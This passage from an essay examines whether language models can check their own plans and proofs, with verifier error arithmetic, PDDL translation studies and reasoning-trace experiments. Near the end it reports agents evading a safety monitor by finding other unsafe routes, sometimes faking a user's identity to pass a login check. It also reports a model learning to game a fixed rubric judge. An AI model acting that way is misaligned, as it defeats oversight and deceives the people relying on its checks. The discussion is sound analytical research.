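| Only the order to verify each action | 64.0% |
| A general request to verify the plan by reasoning step by step | 57.5% |

Gemini gained almost nothing from criticising itself when given the general request. The model and the loop stayed the same, so the improvement came from telling the model how to check. This may not explain the whole difference between the two studies, because Stechly and colleagues used a different model and different prompts.

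Gemini's errors were also different. It rarely rejected a valid plan and usually erred by accepting an invalid one. Such errors do less harm in this kind of loop, because a valid first plan is kept, but they are worse for a user who wants a guarantee that the plan is valid.

As with GPT-4, good checking couldn't make up for poor proposals. On Blocksworld problems with misleading names, Gemini solved 22.3% with one answer, 37.8% with self-critique and voting, and 37.3% with the plan validator VAL.

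Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found much less benefit from a method called Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its draft up to three times. It used about five times as many tokens as a single answer and never raised a model's success rate by more than five percentage points. But the researchers allowed the critique to report only mechanical errors, such as unknown names and bad formatting, and not the impossible actions that made most of the plans fail. Both this result and Gemini's suggest that a critique helps little if it doesn't check the preconditions.

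Kambhampati's fifth premise was a fair summary of GPT-4 in 2023, but it is hard to reconcile with Gemini's results as a general claim about language models.

### Training with VAL's comments

Verma, La and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, tried to train models to check their plans as they write them. Their method, PDDL-Instruct, has two phases. First, the model learns from valid and deliberately faulty plans, with explanations of why each action is possible or impossible. Then it writes plans that give the state before and after each action, much like the tables for Candidates 2 and 3. VAL checks each step, and its feedback guides the next round of training. During the final test, the model gets no help from VAL.

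On Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, the method raised the share of valid plans from 28% to 94% in Blocksworld, from 11% to 79% in Logistics, and from 1% to 64% in Blocksworld with misleading names. Each domain had 100 test tasks. Both phases contributed, since the first alone brought the shares to 78%, 23% and 32%, respectively.

VAL's explanations of errors helped the model most on tasks with misleading names. The trained model solved 64% of these tasks when VAL's feedback included explanations, compared with 49% when it showed only whether each action was valid. In ordinary Blocksworld, the difference was only five points.

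Verma and colleagues counted valid plans but didn't test whether the trained model could tell a valid plan from an invalid one. They list self-verification as future work. The model may check each action against the state it has just written, or it may have become so good at choosing actions that it seldom needs to check them. Three domains are too few to show that the skill would carry over to unfamiliar ones. The small model that Belcamino and colleagues trained failed completely in unfamiliar domains.

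### Marking olympiad proofs

Checking a mathematical proof written in ordinary language is harder than checking a Blocksworld plan, because nobody has listed the preconditions of every step. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions to 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. They found 780 wrong steps, counting a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked proper justification or relied on an earlier mistake.

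The three models then graded their own solutions. On all but a few problems, the share of a model's verdicts that matched the experts' was higher than the share of steps it had got right, and this held for all three models. Pandit and colleagues conclude that verifying a solution tends to be easier than generating one.

That comparison sets a low standard. If a model got 60% of its steps right and then approved every step without checking, 60% of its verdicts would match the experts'. To beat that rate, it only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones. The result shows that the models' self-checking was useful on balance, but a model could pass this test and still miss most of its mistakes.

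In a further test, 29 models checked the full set of solutions, and the weaker ones approved nearly everything. Judging by its overall scores, GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 14% of the wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4 caught roughly 44% of the wrong ones. The best verifiers were broadly the models best at solving hard mathematics, so some ability to solve problems may be necessary for checking solutions. One mid-sized open model approved a general claim that Gemini had proved for only a single value, apparently without detecting the gap.

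A strong model's mistakes are also harder to find. All three models were best at catching errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest at solving these problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching its own errors. Better models may therefore not become better at checking themselves, because their remaining errors may also become subtler.

How well a model checks steps also depends on how it does the checking. The score of gpt-oss-120B for marking steps rose from 61 to 75 out of 100 when it could reason at length. Taking a majority vote over many quick verdicts did not improve a smaller version's score. Each step of a proof builds on earlier ones, so quick checks may all miss the same error. GPT-5 also located the first error more reliably when asked to label every step than when asked for the first error directly, and Gemini gained even more from this change.

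GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in 2025, and newer models are much better at mathematics, so these scores probably understate what the best models can do now.

### Separate proposers and critics

A system can also use one model to propose plans and another to check them. In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge solutions. The copy read two solutions to the same problem and gave each a score from 0 to 10, with reasons. Before training, it gave nearly everything a high score. Afterwards, it was much better at judging whether each solution was correct, even when both were wrong. A majority vote can't detect that error if the wrong solutions agree.

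The trained copy could also evaluate the output of a model four times its size. On one set of competition problems, it helped the larger model reach 77% accuracy with about three-quarters of the tokens that voting needed.

Training the copy to judge hardly changed its ability to solve problems. It solved 78% of one competition set and 68% of another, compared with 77% and 66% for the original model. A model can therefore get much better at judging while its solving stays almost the same, so judging isn't just a by-product of solving. A model that judges its own plans poorly may need practice at judging more than it needs to become a better planner.

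In robotics, a critic can judge a plan by its predicted outcome instead of by reading the plan. *Verify2Act* (2026) describes a system in which a model that handles images and text proposes a plan, such as putting a red block to the left of a blue one. A second model predicts the outcome, and a critic uses that prediction to accept or reject the plan. The proposer alone was right in 93% of trials, which left little room for improvement, and the critic raised this to 100%. The check added 24 seconds to each round of planning, which took 3.4 seconds without it.

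The critic judged predicted results, so it was no help when the predictions had little to do with the real results. When the researchers substituted another prediction model, the system couldn't verify 38% of its plans within the allowed number of attempts and carried them out anyway. These plans succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 59% for the plans the critic had approved.

### "Let me check"

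Reasoning models often seem to check their plans without being asked. Kambhampati's group published part of a trace that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for a Blocksworld task with misleading names. The trace includes the sentence "Let me check each step's prerequisites and effects." For the first action, "feast d from c", the model then lists three conditions and notes that each holds at the start. These are the correct three conditions, and in ordinary words they mean that d is on c, d is clear and the arm is empty.

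Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, warn against taking a model's intermediate text at face value. Models learn from human writing, which is full of phrases like "wait a minute" and "aha", so they would produce these phrases whether or not anything had gone wrong or become clear. A person's "aha" usually marks a change in what they understand, but when a model writes it, the only change is that the text going into the next step is one word longer.

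This argument works well for "aha", which carries no information about the task. It is weaker for a line such as "c is clear", because the model can use that fact in its next step, though experiments are needed to tell whether it does.

Kambhampati and colleagues describe experiments with small models that learned to find paths through mazes. The training examples included full traces of a standard search program's steps, so the researchers could check the models' own traces mechanically. Whether a trace was valid was only loosely correlated with whether the path was correct, especially in unfamiliar kinds of maze. The researchers then trained other models on traces that belonged to different mazes, and these models did as well or better. Performance dipped only when the training examples mixed matching and mismatched traces. The researchers suspect that a consistent pattern in the traces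 matters more for training than a meaningful one.

A longer trace also wasn't a sign of harder thinking. Models trained on complicated mazes often failed when there were no walls, and they wrote extremely long traces for these trivial problems, in many cases until they ran out of space.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (September 2026), Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, including Kambhampati, tested the same idea on arithmetic. They trained small models on puzzles such as finding the number of organs in a salt marsh full of manatees. A program can check each line of a trace against the quantities that step should use. The training puzzles needed up to 15 operations, and all their traces were valid.

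On puzzles of that size, nearly every correct answer had a valid trace. On puzzles with 23 operations, the model got 58% right, and 31.6% of the correct answers had invalid traces. About half of the invalid traces had no arithmetic error or other fault that a reader could spot without going back to the puzzle.

A trace can reach the right answer using the wrong quantity if that quantity happens to have the right value. Suppose each marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A trace that adds the number of manatees where it should add the number of glands gets the same total. The program reasonably marks that step invalid, because the same reasoning would give the wrong total if each marsh had 20 manatees.

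The researchers also damaged the training traces in various ways and compared the results.

| Traces used in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Traces from other puzzles | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
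| No traces | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The models trained on other puzzles' traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they solved 82% of the short puzzles in the range they had trained on. The model that wrote no trace did better, so the mismatched traces didn't help, and the 82% is not strong evidence that a trace's content is irrelevant. On the longest puzzles, both groups scored barely above the 15% that a model would get by always answering zero.

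The results with scrambled traces are harder to reconcile with reading a trace as an argument. A model whose traces began with a jumble of words did as well as one trained on clean traces, although none of its traces passed the program's check. However, the jumble still contained the right names and numbers, and the rest of the trace was intact. Scrambling more of the trace sharply reduced accuracy on the longer puzzles.

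Puduppully and colleagues also examined an earlier claim that models trained on these puzzles plan ahead, which was based on the finding that they usually compute only the quantities they need. But the training traces also included only the needed quantities, and every training puzzle asked about the last quantity in a chain. When the researchers asked about a quantity in the middle of the chain, the model sometimes kept computing towards the end. In puzzles with 20 operations, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. The increase shows some habit from training, but the other 96% of correct answers had no unnecessary steps, so the model was evidently also responding to what the new question required.

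### Does anything depend on the verdict?

The best reply to Kambhampati's group comes from their own table. On puzzles with 20 operations, the model trained on correct traces solved 83%, while the model trained on mismatched traces solved 17%. Meaningful intermediate steps made a large difference once the problems were hard enough to need them. Bohnet and colleagues found something similar in planning tasks, where Gemini's self-critique barely helped until the prompt made it write out preconditions and states.

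An invalid trace also doesn't prove that a model did no useful work, since the model may do some of the work internally. Puduppully and colleagues accept this and warn against extending results from such small models directly to the most advanced ones. They claim that a correct answer and a plausible trace don't establish that the trace is sound, particularly on problems harder than those in training.

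A passage in a trace is a check only if its verdict depends on whether the plan works and what the model does next depends on the verdict. GPT-4's judgements of graph colourings failed the first condition. The self-critique loop that Gemini used guarantees the second, because a program reads the verdict and either stops or asks for another plan. Inside a trace, the second condition isn't guaranteed, because a model could write that step 4 is impossible and then give the same plan as its answer.

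Researchers could test this by changing a line in the middle of a trace, for instance from "c is clear" to "c is covered", and seeing whether the model repairs the plan. Outsiders can run this test on open models but not on the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, because these companies don't show their models' full traces, according to Kambhampati and colleagues.

Most users will have only the model's text to judge by. In another study by Kambhampati's group, people saw answers they couldn't verify, some with a reasoning trace or a summary of one and some without. The traces and summaries made them more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers.

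## What happens when the verifier is flawed or missing

A person who decides whether to believe a model's explanation is acting as a verifier, but not a sound one. Sound verifiers are rare outside formal domains, and a plan can pass one and still fail.

Suppose a family is going to a wedding by train, and an aunt looks over the itinerary and approves it. The trip can still go wrong in three ways:

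- The aunt overlooks a connection where the second train leaves before the first arrives. The verifier has made a mistake.
- She checks every connection correctly but uses last year's timetable. The action model is wrong.
- The timetable is current and the connections work, but nobody mentioned that the grandfather uses a wheelchair, and one station has only stairs. The stated goal leaves out something that matters.

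If the aunt had checked more carefully, she would have prevented only the missed connection. Abdulaziz and Lammich's formally verified plan checker has the same limit. It would still approve a plan to move a slippery block, or a plan to build the right tower on the wrong table if the goal didn't specify which table.

### Accepted plans that don't work

The formula for a model's judgement of its own plans, *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*), applies to any verifier. As before, *p* is the share of candidates that are valid. The verifier accepts a share *a* of the valid candidates and a share *b* of the invalid ones.

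Take a verifier that accepts 95% of valid plans and 10% of invalid ones, and give it 1,000 candidates for each of two tasks.

| | Easier task (*p* = 0.2) | Harder task (*p* = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid candidates | 200 | 20 |
| Valid candidates accepted | 190 | 19 |
| Invalid candidates accepted | 80 | 98 |
| Share of accepted plans that are valid | 70% | 16% |

The verifier is equally accurate on both tasks, but its approval is much weaker evidence of a valid plan on the harder one because there are many more invalid candidates it could wrongly accept.

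Generating candidates until the verifier accepts one makes it more likely that the user gets a plan, but not that the plan is valid. This takes about four tries on average for the easier task and between eight and nine for the harder one. If the tries are independent, a rejection doesn't affect the next candidate or how the verifier will judge it, so a plan accepted on the harder task has the same 16% chance of being valid whether it took two tries or fifty. With a sound verifier, *b* is zero, so every accepted plan is valid however many tries it took.

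A second verifier would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, approval from both would raise the 16% to about 65%. Running the same verifier again may repeat the same mistake.

### Programs that pass their tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this limit in programming, where the usual verifier is a set of tests. They had models write many programs for each of many short tasks, kept the programs that passed the ordinary tests, and ran those on a much larger set of tests. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. One faulty program also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the ordinary tests because they contained no decimals.

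Among programs that passed the ordinary tests, those from weaker models failed the larger set of tests more often. For some models, the accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts. Such a model can't match GPT-4o by making more attempts, however much computing power it has.

Stroebl and colleagues also gave each correct program one point and subtracted points for each faulty one that passed. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even with no points deducted for extra tries. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero.

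The share of faulty programs among the accepted ones rose with the number of tries because tasks differ in difficulty, so the rise doesn't contradict the arithmetic. Suppose half the tasks are like the easier one in the table and half are like the harder one. Among plans accepted on the first try, 54% are valid, because most of them come from the easier tasks. If tries continue until every task has an accepted plan, the valid share falls to 43%.

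Search can worsen the effects of a flawed verifier's mistakes. A program that explores many partial solutions and keeps the highest-scoring ones will tend to keep those the verifier overrates, and a wider search finds more of them. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that widening such a search can lower accuracy. In the paper's own method, a high score makes the program more likely to keep a step but doesn't guarantee it. The program writes several solutions this way and takes the most common answer. With small models, this gave higher average accuracy than the alternatives on five sets of reasoning problems.

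Voting suits those problems because each has one short answer that different solutions can agree on. It is harder to use for plans, since two valid plans for the same tower may share few steps.

### When a language model describes the task

A language model can turn a plain-language description of a problem into the PDDL files that a classical planner needs. The planner's guarantee then applies only to the problem as the language model wrote it.

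*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL were correct on the Planetarium benchmark. The survey takes this as a warning about wrong preconditions and effects, but the original study didn't test those. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) gave the models a correct action model and asked only for the objects, initial state and goal, so its figures show only how often models misstated a task.

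Of the files that GPT-4o wrote, 94.4% described a solvable task, but only 24.8% described the right one. The 34.2% figure came from a version of Google's Gemma 2 that the researchers had trained for the job. Some mismatches were technical, because the models often added type labels that the action model didn't use. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored these labels.

Newer models have made those figures out of date. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested models on about 60 Planetarium tasks. GPT-5.5 got 93% right, or 98% with an example in the prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 got them all right. The models had up to three attempts at each task, with automatic feedback, but at least 93% of their first attempts were already correct.

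On tasks that involved durations or quantities, 93% to 100% of these two models' files passed every automatic check, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference file. A task can have several correct descriptions, so the true error rate could be much lower than the mismatch rate.

One of the automatic checks was a language model that compared each file with the original request. Rosa and colleagues reviewed 24 of its verdicts by hand, in a test that used an older model, GPT-4.1-mini. The checker had accepted 9 of 17 faithful files and 3 of 7 unfaithful ones. In the formula, *a* would be 0.53 and *b* 0.43, so its approval was weak evidence that a file was faithful, though 24 cases are too few to measure either rate well.

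Sometimes a request is ambiguous, and a verifier can't determine which meaning was intended. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, used goals that video game testers had written informally. All six models translated more than 92% of the goals correctly, and some of the failures came from ambiguous wording.

### Wrong rules

Writing the action model is harder. In *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026) had three AI models write action models from descriptions of eight domains, with 20 attempts at each. They scored each action model by checking whether plans that worked under the correct rules also worked under the generated rules, and vice versa.

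If the generated rules omit the condition that a block must be clear before it is moved, a planner will pull blocks out from under others. If they add a needless condition, the planner may find no plan. Omitting a condition is usually more dangerous, because the user receives a plan that looks fine.

Without feedback, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and a DeepSeek chat model each wrote a perfect-scoring action model in 13 to 30 of 160 attempts. The best combination of language model and feedback produced 46, but the feedback came from plans that worked under the correct rules, which a user with a new problem may not have. Even for Blocksworld, GPT-5-mini never got a perfect score in more than 5 of 20 attempts. All three language models were far from the strongest available in 2026.

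A generated action model can look right and still fail to run, so reading the file is a poor way to judge it. *Agent2World* (2025) reports that on *Text2World* (2025), a benchmark for writing action models from descriptions, directly generated files scored 82.8 out of 100 for resemblance to the correct ones but only 45.5 for whether they could run.

A more practical test is to carry out the resulting plan. Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, had language models write both the rules and the task, passed them to a classical planner, and ran its plans in a simulation that used the correct rules. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, 95 of 106 tasks ended in a working plan. Two produced no plan, and nine produced a plan that failed. The planner had done nothing wrong in those nine cases if the plans followed the rules it was given. (A few failures may have come from translating the plans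 into the simulation's format, which worked about 98% of the time.)

In one domain, a robot moved coloured rings between pegs, and models often left out the rule that a ring can't move while another sits on top of it. So Laule and colleagues added a language-model critic that checked each plan against the plain description, without seeing the PDDL. When they removed the critic, failed plans rose from 9 to 28.

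VAL couldn't have replaced that critic. It checks a plan against the PDDL, so it would have accepted moving a ring from the bottom of a stack if the PDDL allowed it. The critic could make mistakes, but it had access to the description that the PDDL was supposed to capture. A less reliable check can therefore be more useful than a sound one if it tests an assumption that the sound check relies on.

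Using PDDL was worth the extra effort in this experiment. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 79 of the 106 tasks when it reasoned step by step and wrote the plans itself.

### A sign error in October

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two related ones, according to a Retraction Watch report cited in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

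Lean, a sound verifier, was available, but OpenAI had not used it to check every result. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and OpenAI had warned that some of the others might contain errors. Lean would reject an argument invalidated by a sign error, so the three manuscripts presumably lacked complete Lean proofs. OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the mistake, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae credits outside experts.

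The three flawed manuscripts among the 722 can't be used to estimate an error rate, because people had barely started reading the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious. The three also show how a mistake can spread when later work builds on it, just as a false belief about one step of a plan can spoil the steps that follow.

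Human checkers are much slower than the model. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and thought seven were relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In the same article, Alex Townsend of Cornell says OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first. That would have given mathematicians more time to consider questions that Lean can't answer. Lean verifies that a proof supports the theorem as written in Lean, but people still have to confirm that this is the theorem they meant.

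### Essays, strategies and holidays

Many plans have no formal verifier. A program can check whether a holiday fits the budget and the museums are open, but not whether a tired family will enjoy three museums in one day. Business strategy is even harder to check, because the effect of an action depends on how competitors respond, and the company can't go back and try the alternative. People may not even agree on what makes an essay successful.

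People often rely on rubrics (lists of criteria) and their own judgement. The main argument for this is that recognising good work can be easier than producing it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* supports this with an experiment in which two small models wrote several short stories for each prompt and picked the best by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2, the outside judge, preferred the chosen stories to single attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of stories. After the smaller model was trained on its own comparisons, human readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

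Another advantage of human judgement is that people can notice problems nobody has listed. The aunt might see the stairs in a photograph of the station and think of the grandfather. Checking the plan against a rubric that covered only cost and connections would never reveal this problem.

But a rubric can stop working once a model trains against it. With a fixed rubric, the model learned to get almost the maximum score from the judge, but its stories did not consistently improve on the original model's. The researchers reduced this problem by comparing stories in pairs and adding a new criterion every 100 training steps. They note that developers increasingly use rubrics to train models for long, open-ended tasks, including planning.

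Training against a flawed verifier can be worse than repeated sampling. With independent samples, the share of invalid plans that the verifier accepts, *b*, stays the same. Training can raise *b* because the model can learn to produce more of the faults that the verifier misses.

An agent can also get around a check while carrying out a task. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that used software tools to carry out transactions. A monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one unsafe route, the agents found another, sometimes by making up a user's identity to get past a login check. This is a single study, and Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very weak. Still, a monitor that approves each action separately could miss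 what is wrong with the whole plan.

### How many people would pass

Soundness is always relative to an action model, so anyone who holds that planning requires a sound verifier has to say which model they mean. If the action model must be true, then a classical planner with an outdated timetable isn't planning, which is hard to accept because it runs the same kind of search as it would with a current one.

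The requirement might instead be soundness relative to the planner's beliefs. A planner relying on an old timetable could then meet it, but would still have to catch every clash among its beliefs, which people don't do. The fire commander who sent for a ladder belt presumably knew that such belts are made to fit over thick coats, but still didn't foresee that the woman would slip through.

Kambhampati's condition is weaker in one respect, since it requires only the ability to establish that a plan is correct. Nobody can establish from first principles that a business strategy will work, or that a family will enjoy its holiday. If this means that people don't really plan these things and only make proposals they hope to repair later, then a language model that proposes without proof is doing what people do in these cases.

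A weaker requirement is that the check be informative, meaning it accepts valid plans at a higher rate than invalid ones (*a* > *b*). The aunt probably meets this standard, and so did Gemini when it checked its Blocksworld plans action by action. GPT-4 didn't meet it when it judged its own graph colourings. But a verifier that accepts 51% of valid plans and 50% of invalid ones would also pass, so anyone who wants a stricter standard has to say how good a check must be before proposing plans counts as planning.
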